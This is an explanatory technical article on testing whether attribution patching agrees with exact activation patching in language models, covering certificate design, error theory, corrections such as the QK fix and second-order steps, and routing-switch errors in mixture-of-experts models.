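# How to test whether attribution patching can be trusted on a new model architecture

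## Exact patching, attribution patching, and what a certificate has to state

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A large model has a huge number of internal parts, and any one behaviour may depend on only a few of them, so much of the work begins with finding those few. The direct way is to alter one part, run the model again and measure what changes. Researchers call this activation patching, or exact patching when they need to distinguish it from attribution patching, which approximates it.

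Attribution patching approximates exact patching by estimating the result of every such alteration at once, from a single gradient calculation. On a large model it can take tens of thousands of times less computation, but its estimates are sometimes badly wrong. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the two methods on two robot-control models and found near-perfect agreement on one and none on the other. Good results on familiar models therefore don't establish that attribution patching can be trusted on a new architecture, so someone has to check it there. A certificate is a written statement of exactly what that check established, with a confidence level attached.

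### A sentence with a missing name

Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method, explains it with the clean prompt "When John and Mary went to the store ...". A competent language model continues this with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes one word, replacing the second "John" with "Mary", so the right continuation is "John". Together they form a prompt pair. The two prompts share almost everything, including the language, the grammar and the need for a name at the end, but differ in which name occurs twice. A part of the model that matters to the difference between them therefore probably has something to do with which name is repeated.

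The metric is the single number the analyst computes from the model's output. Before a language model chooses its next word, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. A natural metric here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is high on the clean prompt and low on the corrupted one. The subtraction cancels any effect that raises the logits of all names equally.

Results from a single prompt pair can reflect quirks of that pair, which is one reason to use many. For example, "John" is the more common of the two names, and Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, favours it by about 1 logit, when the whole logit difference is only about 3. Swapping the two prompts' roles and averaging the results cancels this bias.

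A component is any part of the network that the analyst can alter separately, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), a single neuron, an expert or the output of a whole layer. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the network, and a finer division means more components to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count each neuron separately at each position in the text. Counted this way, Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words and word fragments).

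### Exact patching

For one component and one prompt pair, exact patching goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the component's activation, meaning the numbers it outputs.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Subtract the metric in step 1 from the metric in step 3.

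Write $a_i$ for the activation of component $i$ on the clean prompt, $a_i'$ for its activation on the corrupted prompt, and $M$ for the metric on the clean prompt. The exact effect is

$$\Delta_i = M(a_i \leftarrow a_i') - M(a_i).$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and falls to 1.9 when one head receives its corrupted activation. The head's exact effect for this prompt pair is −1.1. A component's overall exact effect is the average over all prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues then take the absolute value, since components that hurt the right answer are equally part of the mechanism. A component is important if this absolute value reaches a threshold that the analyst fixed in advance.

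The patch can also run in the other direction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, start from the corrupted prompt and restore one clean activation at a time. The two directions can give different results. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right name. Corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still produces the name, while restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one in a clean run ruins the answer, and restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back.

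Zhang and Nanda trace exact patching, which is older than its current name, to work by Vig and colleagues in 2020 and to the "causal tracing" of Meng and colleagues in 2022. Its weakness has always been the compute it requires. Every component needs its own run on every prompt pair, so the compute grows with the number of components times the number of pairs.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces step 3 with an estimate. A gradient gives, for each number inside the model, the rate at which the metric changes when that number moves a little and everything downstream responds. Exact patching moves the number by a known distance, from its clean value to its corrupted value. Rate times distance estimates the change in the metric. An activation usually consists of many numbers, so the method does this for each of them and adds up the results:

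$$g_i = (a_i' - a_i)^\top \, \nabla_{a_i} M.$$

Here $g_i$ is the cheap score, and the gradient $\nabla_{a_i} M$ comes from the clean run.

Suppose the head above outputs three numbers: 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4 on the clean prompt, and 0.1, −0.1 and 0.4 on the corrupted one. The differences are −0.8, 0.1 and 0. If the gradients are 1.5, −2.0 and 0.7, the products are −1.2, −0.2 and 0, and the attribution patching score is their sum, −1.4. The estimated patched logit difference is therefore 1.6, while the actual one was 1.9.

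Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, define the error of an attribution patching score as the exact effect minus the estimate, $e_i = \Delta_i - g_i$, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses the same definition. In the example, the error is +0.3 because the formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, a straight line through the clean run, while the model's actual response bends or saturates away from that run.

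Attribution patching saves compute because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the model. After that pass and one forward run on each prompt, the analyst needs only subtraction, multiplication and addition to estimate every component's effect. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward runs, so the whole procedure takes the equivalent of about four forward runs per prompt pair, however many components there are. Nanda worked out the ratio for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, or about 30,000 times the compute of attribution patching.

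The arithmetic is older than its use in interpretability. Kramár and colleagues cite papers from 2016 and 2017 that used similar estimates to decide which parts of a network to prune.

### False positives and missed components

Researchers should rarely treat attribution patching scores as final. Nanda proposed them as a way to generate hypotheses, and Kramár and colleagues use them as a filter. They rank components by the size of their scores, then work down from the top with exact patching. This exposes scores that are too high, but it can miss components whose scores are too low.

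In an invented running example, a model on a new architecture has 40,000 components, and the analyst has 500 name-completion prompt pairs. Exact patching of every component on every pair would take 40,000 × 500 = 20 million runs, or more than eleven days at an assumed 20 runs a second. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as 2,000 runs, which is under two minutes. The analyst takes the 200 components with the largest attribution scores and patches each one exactly on all 500 pairs, which adds 100,000 runs, or about an hour and twenty minutes. These 200 components are the verified list, and 60 of them turn out to be important.

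The other 140 were false positives, with high attribution scores but small exact effects. They took some computing time to check but did no other harm, because the exact measurements identified all of them. An attribution method that produced hundreds of false positives would still be usable if each took this little time to check.

Nobody has exactly patched any of the other 39,800 components, which form the remainder. If an important component received a low attribution patching score, it is a missed component in the remainder. The procedure so far would not reveal it, because the analyst would see the same 60 components on the verified list whether or not any had been missed. If one in a thousand components in the remainder were important, there would be about 40 missed components, and the verified list would contain only about three fifths of the true set.

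Extending the list of exactly patched components from 200 to 400 takes another 100,000 runs and catches only the missed components that ranked between 201st and 400th. A component with a large exact effect may rank anywhere, because its attribution score can be close to zero when the gradient at the clean run is close to zero. Exactly patching every component outside the original 200 would take 19.9 million more runs, which is the computation that attribution patching was supposed to avoid. This is why Nanda thinks false negatives matter far more than false positives, and why a check on a new architecture should put most of its effort into the components left off the list.

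### The parts of a certificate

"Attribution patching works on this model" is too vague to be true or false. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a useful template for claims of this sort. The analyst writes the claim as the average of a bounded score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, and then reports an interval for that average at a stated confidence level. For the running example, a certificate might read:

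> Of the 39,800 components outside the verified list, at most *m* have an average exact effect at or above the threshold. This holds with 95% confidence for the stated 500 name-completion pairs, when corrupted prompts swap the giver's name, corrupted activations are patched into clean runs, and the metric is the logit difference.

The check has to supply the number *m*. Changing almost any of the other details can change the result, even though they can look minor.

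A certificate has to state **the set of components** it covers. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, attribution patching scores were close to the exact effects for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers, but poor for the residual stream, the running total to which all the layers add their outputs. A certificate for heads is therefore no evidence about the residual stream of the same model, let alone about another model. The certificate also has to state which positions are patched, because a head patched at every position is a different component from the same head patched only at the last word.

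**The prompt distribution.** Kramár and colleagues noticed components that had a real effect on only one prompt, for example because they responded to one particular name. Averaging over a varied set of prompts makes such a component look unimportant, though it might exceed the threshold on a narrower set. The certificate should also state whether it covers only the 500 pairs or the wider population the analyst drew them from, since the wider claim needs more evidence.

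**The corruption.** Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corruption can change the results. In GPT-2 XL, they patched blocks of adjacent layers on prompts about facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The peak effect was two to five times as high when they added random noise to the subject as when they swapped in another subject, such as the Colosseum. On the name task in GPT-2 small, corrupting the second mention of the repeated name revealed at most one of three heads that copy the answer to the output, while corrupting the two names in the opening clause revealed all three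 under almost every variant they tried. These are differences between exact effects, before any approximation. The direction of the patch also belongs under this heading.

**The metric.** GPT-2 small has a head that lowers the model's score for the right name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping names, they found this head with the logit difference but missed it with the probability of the right name. That probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03, and the head's effect didn't stand out. The metric can also affect how well exact and attribution patching agree. Kramár and colleagues warn that the logit difference might make attribution patching look more accurate than it is, because this metric is linear in the model's final scores, and they report their main results with the negative log probability instead. An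 analyst therefore needs to certify agreement on the same metric the search will use.

**The measure of error.** Zhang and colleagues use the mean absolute error, the average size of $e_i$ over all components. This suits someone who wants good estimates for components overall, but it reveals little about missed components. In a model with 40,000 components, one attribution score that is off by 2 logits raises the mean absolute error by 0.00005. For a search, a count of missed components is closer to what the analyst cares about, so the certificate above uses one.

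Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but they rank components by the average absolute value of the attribution patching estimates across pairs. A component with an effect of +1 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half therefore has an exact importance of 0 but a score of 1, even if every estimate is perfect. They do this deliberately, to make it less likely that opposite effects cancel and hide a component. This is sensible for a filter, but it produces disagreement unrelated to the quality of the gradient estimate, so the certificate should state whether it takes absolute values before or after averaging.

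The **confidence level**, such as 95%, describes the random sampling behind the check, so the analyst has to say whether the components to patch, the prompts, or both were chosen at random. The stopping rule also matters because, as Asiaee points out, an ordinary interval assumes the number of runs was fixed in advance and loses its guarantee if the analyst keeps looking at the results and stops when they look favourable. Some intervals remain valid under this kind of monitoring, but they are usually wider.

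One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of tests. It compared a small digit-recognition network with a simplified version that kept half the units in one layer. Each test swapped the values of some of those units between two images and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. When each unit had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, the networks agreed about 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. When the chance was one in two, the same two networks agreed about 69% of the time, and no such certificate was possible.

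### Whether exact patching measures the right thing

A certificate of this kind covers agreement between attribution patching scores and exact effects. It uses the exact effects as ground truth without testing whether that is justified. Asiaee states that certifying an estimate doesn't show that the metric captures the real mechanism.

The main worry is interaction between components. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) give the example of a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 when patched. The head might contribute a different amount if an earlier head had changed. Patching one component at a time generally can't test this, because it never puts the model in the states where an interaction would show clearly. Across 185 runs on three language models, they used the connection between two attention layers to work out what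 an interaction between them would look like. In 171 of those runs, that interaction would have been more than ten times as visible (in mean square) with both layers patched together as with each patched separately.

How much this matters in practice varies. Kadu and colleagues also tested it on pairs of heads from the name-completion mechanism in GPT-2 small. They held the later head's output fixed at chosen values and compared its effect before and after changing the earlier head. In the typical run the effect shifted by 2.6% of its usual size, which is reassuring, but the worst single state in a typical run was off by about 17%. The test leaves out any influence the earlier head has by changing the later head's output.

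Redundancy complicates a certificate. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when another head fails, so exact patching of a head with a backup can show little or no effect. Nanda observes that attribution patching will often still flag such a head, because its linear estimate doesn't capture the full compensation. Measured against exact patching, the high score is a false positive, so verification will remove the head from the list. Someone who wants to know which heads contribute to the behavior in the intact model might prefer to keep it.

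## What the mathematics says about the size of the error

The error of an attribution patching score has an exact formula. The formula explains which kinds of component are likely to get inaccurate scores, and it has led to several improvements to the method. An analyst can't use it to find out how big the errors are on a new model, because it contains a quantity that takes more computation to estimate than exact patching does.

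### The error as a Taylor remainder

Imagine sliding one component's activation gradually from its clean value $a$ to its corrupted value $a'$, while everything downstream responds. Write $\delta = a' - a$ for the whole distance and $\varphi(t) = M(a + t\delta)$ for the metric after a fraction $t$ of it. Then $\varphi(0)$ is the metric on the clean run, $\varphi(1)$ is the metric on the patched run, and

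$$\Delta = \varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = \int_0^1 \varphi'(t)\,dt, \qquad g = \varphi'(0).$$

The exact effect is the average slope over the whole path, while the attribution patching score is the slope at the very start. Subtracting one from the other and integrating by parts gives the error:

$$e = \Delta - g = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\delta^\top H(a + t\delta)\,\delta\,dt.$$

Here $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation. It measures curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. If the curvature stays the same along the path, the integral is half the curvature at the start. Otherwise there is also a remainder $\Phi$:

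$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H(a)\,\delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \tfrac{1}{6} L \lVert\delta\rVert^3,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the Hessian can change along the path. *When Attribution Patching Lies*, by Zhang and Wang, builds its diagnostics on this decomposition.

Halving the distance $\delta$ halves the score but cuts the curvature term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. Attribution patching should therefore be most accurate on components whose activations differ little between the two prompts. This fits Nanda's finding that the method works well for single heads and poorly for the residual stream, where a patch replaces far more.

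### A component with a gradient near zero

Attribution patching can fail completely when a curve flattens out. Suppose a component outputs one number $z$, and the logit difference is $M = 3\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The component outputs 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted prompt.

Exact patching moves the logit difference from 2.99 to 0.36, an effect of −2.63. The slope of $M$ at $z = 6$ is 0.0074. Multiplying it by the change in $z$ of −8 gives an attribution patching score of −0.06, about a forty-fifth of the exact effect. Attribution patching would miss this component at any threshold between 0.06 and 2.63.

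Patching in the other direction, from −2 to 6, happens to give an accurate score. The slope at −2 is 0.315, so the score is +2.52, and the exact effect is +2.63. The score for the same component can therefore be very inaccurate or fairly accurate, depending on which run supplies the gradient.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found that flat curves cause many of the missed components in real language models. An attention head compares a query from one position with keys from the others, then uses a function called softmax to turn the results into attention weights that add up to 1. When only one key changes, softmax reduces to exactly the sigmoid above. If the head already puts nearly all its weight on that key's word, or nearly none, the gradient for the key is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues gave Pythia-12B, an open language model, the prompt "City: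 Barcelona, Country:" and took corrupted activations from a version about Beijing. Attribution patching ranked many queries and keys with large exact effects far too low, and many of these had changed the attention weights substantially.

Their repair, the QK fix, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens afterwards. For a query it replaces the usual score with

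$$g_i^{\text{QK}} = (w_i^{\text{patched}} - w^{\text{clean}})^\top\, \nabla_w M,$$

where $w$ is the list of attention weights. For a key, the analyst adds up this quantity over all the queries that read it. In the sigmoid example, with the sigmoid as the attention weight, the fix would give −2.63 exactly, because everything after the weight is linear. It takes less compute than two forward runs for all queries and keys together.

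Attention can also hide a component when the curve isn't flat. Because the weights must add up to 1, lowering one raises the others, which may make up for the loss. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives this redistribution as one reason gradients vanish for influential attention scores, and proposes a modified backward pass called GIM. In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the typical attention head's error from 4.4% to 2.6%. But on 12 of 13 tasks it significantly increased the errors on the five most important heads, which are the ones a search is meant to find.

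The other failure mode Kramár and colleagues describe is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so the exact effect is +0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 10%, the score becomes 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the exact effect.

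They address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. In a model with $n$ layers, the new score for one prompt pair is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \bigl|g_i^{(\ell)}\bigr|,$$

where $g_i^{(\ell)}$ is the score with layer $\ell$ blocked. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves 5.0, blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves 0.05. The new score is 5.5 / 11 = 0.5, ten times the old one. (That it equals the exact effect is a coincidence of these numbers.)

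The evidence that cancellation caused errors is weaker than the evidence that saturation did. GradDrop corrected the especially bad scores of three neurons in Pythia-12B. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as cancellation predicts, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop also helps less when results are averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to vary from pair to pair. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend the QK fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They call the combination of the QK fix and GradDrop AtP*, and say that it may still miss components. They also couldn't rule out qualitatively different behaviour in models that depart from the standard transformer design.

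### Curvature in the rest of the network

An analyst cannot reliably spot bad scores by looking at each component on its own. The curvature of a neuron's activation function, for example, is easy to calculate, but Zhang and Wang found that this local curvature had a correlation of only 0.04 with the curvature of the metric, which depends on everything downstream. Across three model families, the metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature. Using local curvature to correct the scores produced errors above 750%.

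Their own results for neurons seem to contradict their conclusion that most of the error comes from the downstream network. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has the same exact effect as patching it just after, because the value before determines the value after. Yet the median error on Pythia-410M was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it, and on Pythia-2.8B it was 35.4% and 6.2%. The activation function therefore seems to cause most of the error for neurons, although the size of that error can't be judged from the function's curvature at the clean value. It is therefore better to patch neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did.

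### Correcting the score with second derivatives

The analyst can calculate the leading part of the error, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, and add it to the score. This Hessian-vector correction needs only the Hessian's product with $\delta$, which comes from differentiating the gradient, and not the full Hessian, which would be enormous. When the patch is large, Zhang and Wang divide the path into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at each one, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

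Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a related result in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). Taking the gradient halfway along the path, instead of at the start, cancels the curvature term altogether and leaves only a third-order error, provided the metric is smooth enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends averaging the gradient over the whole path as the remedy for saturation. The sigmoid example shows how differently these methods can behave on one curve:

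| Method | From 6 to −2 | From −2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | −2.63 | +2.63 |
| Attribution patching | −0.06 | +2.52 |
| One correction step | −0.29 | +10.20 |
| Five correction steps | −2.76 | +2.72 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | −2.52 | +2.52 |

One correction step barely improves the estimate in the first direction, and in the second it turns a good estimate into one almost four times too large. This happens because the slope is rising steeply at −2, and the correction assumes that it keeps rising all the way to 6.

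Zhang and Wang found the same thing in a real model. They measured the top-5 error, which is the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. They used three tasks: name completion, factual recall, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" with a later year.

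| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Greater-than | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
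| Greater-than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the name task, Pythia-410M's error more than doubled after one step, while every other model's fell. The error varied at least as much between tasks as between models. The same Llama model had errors of about 20% on names and 53% on facts, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

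The factual results are also a problem for the theory. If the error were only a Taylor remainder, more steps should make it disappear, but five steps left between 32% and 64%. Integrated gradients, which averages the slope over many points on the path, should also converge to the exact effect, but on Pythia-410M's name task its error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Either the response changes too sharply for this many points to capture, or something else contributes, such as a mismatch in what the two calculations hold fixed.

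The corrections save compute only if one calculation covers many components. Zhang and Wang compute the second-order terms for all components jointly, in two backward passes, which took 2.2 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M against 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. But the joint calculation gives component $i$ the value $\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\delta_j$, which includes its interactions with every other component. The exact effect of patching $i$ alone depends on $H_{ii}$ and not on those interactions. Isolating the $H_{ii}$ term generally takes a separate calculation for each component, and exact patching would then take less compute, since it needs only one forward run per component. The midpoint gradient has the same drawback.

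### The reliability score as a detector

The correction can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define the reliability score of a component as the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2|g|}.$$

Despite its name, a high value of $\tilde{R}$ means the estimate is unreliable. When $\tilde{R}$ is near 1, the omitted curvature is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. In the first direction of the sigmoid example, $\tilde{R}$ is about 4, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable but understates the actual error, which is about 44 times the estimate.

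The reliability score can flag a head that attribution patching underestimates. In GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names had an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so verifying only the 20 top-ranked heads would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

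The results were more mixed across 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang tested whether the reliability score could identify bad estimates, meaning those with errors above 50%. The area under the curve was 0.70, so a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 0.3 threshold flagged 40% of components, or about 1,440. About 520 of these had bad estimates (36% precision), out of about 580 bad estimates in total (89% recall). The remaining 60 or so were among the 2,160 components it didn't flag.

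The score did much better when Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by the size of the patch or of the exact effect. In the upper three quarters, the area under the curve exceeded 0.97 for every model they evaluated. This is encouraging for a search, because missed components have large exact effects by definition. But an analyst can't sort the remaining components by exact effect without patching them, so can sort them only by patch size. The threshold of 0.3 also doesn't carry over reliably. In another of their experiments on Pythia-410M, it flagged only 7% of components, presumably because the mix of components and prompts was different.

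### Why the bound doesn't certify a new model

The bound on the remainder could certify the error of every component without sampling, but only if the analyst knows $L$, and nobody knows $L$ for a new model. Zhang and Wang estimated it by measuring the curvature at the start, middle and end of each path. This can underestimate $L$ but not overestimate it, because the curvature may change faster between those points or in another direction. With these estimates, the error exceeded the supposed upper limit for 18% of the component–prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 5% in Gemma-2-2B. The method also takes more computation than measuring a component's effect directly, because measuring the curvature at the end of the path requires running the model with the component fully patched, and that run already gives the exact effect.

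Deriving a limit from the architecture doesn't work well either. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no overall limit on how steeply its output can change with its input. Limits exist within a restricted range of inputs, but according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, they grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs. These are limits on slope, whereas the error bound needs a limit on how fast curvature changes. Worst-case limits can also multiply from layer to layer, so a factor of 1.5 per layer would reach about eleven million after 40 layers. Zhang and Wang therefore state their result for one component on one input, and offer no theorem for the whole network.

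The derivation also assumes that the metric changes smoothly along the path. A ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for every negative input, has a sharp corner at zero. For negative inputs, its slope and curvature are both zero, so the Hessian-vector correction adds nothing, even if the exact effect is large. In a model that routes text to different experts, the output can even jump. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* that raising the number of derivative steps from five to twenty barely reduced the error in two such models.

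### Formal proofs about circuits

Some researchers prove guarantees about a different property, which is how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that reproduces its behaviour when everything outside the subset is replaced. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a copy of the circuit beside the full model and use a verification program to prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen tolerance. The proof covers every input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. In another version, it covers a continuous range of replacement values for everything outside the circuit.

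Only 19% of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found in a digit-recognition network by testing sampled inputs stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the circuits they found with the verifier did, and these were slightly larger, with about 16 neurons rather than 13. The verifier took about ten minutes to find each circuit, compared with a third of a second for sampling, and about 50 minutes on a network that classifies photographs. All their experiments used small vision networks, and they say that current verification techniques are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

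Even on a model small enough to verify, such a proof wouldn't give the number of missed components. It covers replacing everything outside the circuit at once, while exact patching replaces one component and lets the others change in response. Two components with effects of +2 and −2 could both lie outside a proven circuit if their effects always cancel when both are replaced. The proof also doesn't show whether attribution patching would have given either of them a high score.

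### Using the theory to decide where to sample

The theory is more useful for choosing which components to patch exactly. In the running example, suppose the reliability score flags 40% of the 39,800 components in the remainder, or 15,920, and the analyst has enough compute for 2,000 spot-checks. The analyst might draw 1,500 at random from the flagged group and 500 from the other 23,880. Each missed component found in the flagged group then counts as about 11, and each one found in the other group as about 48. With these weights, the estimated number of missed components is right on average even if the reliability score is worthless on the new architecture, though the estimate would then be less precise.

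The unflagged group therefore still needs spot-checks. The analyst should also recalculate the warning signs for the new model, because patterns from familiar models may not hold there. In GPT-2 small, the estimated $L$ fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. That would suggest sampling the early layers more heavily, but Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend.

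## Controlled tests that find the cause of disagreement

When attribution patching disagrees with exact patching on a new architecture, there are usually several possible causes, such as saturated attention or a jump in the output. A controlled test can identify the cause. The analyst holds one suspected mechanism fixed, remeasures both the exact effects and the attribution patching scores, and checks whether the disagreement disappears.

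1. Choose components and prompt pairs for which both measurements exist.
2. Record what the suspect mechanism did on the clean run, such as which attention weights it produced.
3. Repeat the exact patches while forcing the mechanism to do the same thing again. Everything else responds normally.
4. Recalculate the attribution patching scores, treating the mechanism as a constant.
5. Compare the errors with and without the freeze, and compare the sizes of the exact effects too.

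The sizes of the exact effects matter because a freeze can reduce the error even when the frozen mechanism didn't cause it. If the freeze removes the exact effects, an estimate of zero becomes accurate and the error falls whatever its cause. A fall in error therefore points to the mechanism only if the exact effects stay about as large as before. If the error remains after the freeze, most of it comes from something else.

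In the running example, the 140 false positives are already known cases of disagreement. Patching them again on 50 of the prompt pairs, with one mechanism fixed, would take 7,000 runs, or about six minutes. But these are all overestimates, and underestimates may have a different cause, so the analyst should also test some components from the remainder.

### How one expert can change the choice of another

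The clearest published test of this kind concerns mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary transformer, every word passes through the same feedforward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small router that gives each expert a score for the current word. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and sums their outputs, weighted by score. This lets a model have many more parameters without using them all on every word.

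The experts' weights change smoothly with their router scores, but the selection of experts doesn't. Suppose a layer selects two of three experts, whose router scores are 2.0, 1.1 and 1.0. Softmax over the two selected scores gives weights of 71% and 29%. At full weight, the first expert would not change the logit difference, the second would add 1 to it, and the third would subtract 1. The layer therefore adds 0.29 to the logit difference on the clean run.

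Now the analyst replaces an expert in an earlier layer, which slightly changes the input to this router and raises the third score from 1.0 to 1.2. The layer drops the second expert and runs the third instead. The third expert has a weight of 31%, so it contributes −0.31. The exact effect is −0.60. Attribution patching estimates 0, because the third expert wasn't active in the clean run and a tiny change in its score would have changed nothing.

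Sliding the score gradually from 1.0 to 1.2 shows where the effect comes from. Nothing happens until the score reaches 1.1, when the contribution drops at once from +0.29 to −0.29. It then slides smoothly to −0.31. With $\varphi(t)$ again standing for the metric after a fraction $t$ of the path, and $\tau_j$ for the points where the selection changes,

$$\varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = \int_0^1 \varphi'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \left[\varphi(\tau_j^+) - \varphi(\tau_j^-)\right].$$

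Xu and colleagues prove that the multi-step second-order method converges to the integral and does not include the jumps. In this example, the integral is −0.02 and the jump is −0.58.

Some switches matter less than this one, because the two experts may produce similar outputs or later layers may cancel the difference. Some patches don't cause a switch at all. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines the routing margin as the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. A small disturbance that changes the selection when the margin is narrow may not change it when the margin is wide. The margin here was only 0.1. An analyst can calculate every margin from the clean run and treat narrow ones as a warning that a patch may cause a switch, but the margins don't measure how much a switch would affect the metric.

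### Freezing the later expert choices

Xu and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it. Both select eight experts per layer, the first from a pool of 256 and the second from a pool of 128. They used 158 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. Their metric was the logit of the reference answer minus the logit of the highest-scoring alternative on the clean run.

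At the last position of the question, they replaced an active expert with an inactive one in one, two or three chosen layers. Unlike the patches described so far, these don't use a corrupted prompt. On 24 of the questions, they measured the exact effects of 32 combinations, 16 with two replacements and 16 with three. They then tested how well each method could identify the five combinations with the largest effects.

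Attribution patching found 54.2% of the true top five on Qwen3.6 and 62.5% on Gemma4, compared with 15.6% for random picks. The five-step second-order method found 63.3% and 78.3%, but still missed more than a third of the true top five on Qwen3.6.

Xu and colleagues then reran the same 32 combinations with the expert selections in the other layers fixed to those of the clean run. The weights of the selected experts and everything else in the model could still change.

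| | Qwen3.6, free | Qwen3.6, fixed | Gemma4, free | Gemma4, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of exact effect | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
| Average error of five-step method | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |
| Top-5 recall of five-step method | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

Freezing expert selection reduced the five-step method's error by a factor of about 220 on Qwen3.6 and 88 on Gemma4, and the error fell on every question. The exact effects kept 91% and 93% of their average size, so the error didn't fall because the effects had disappeared. This is strong evidence that changes in expert selection caused nearly all of the error.

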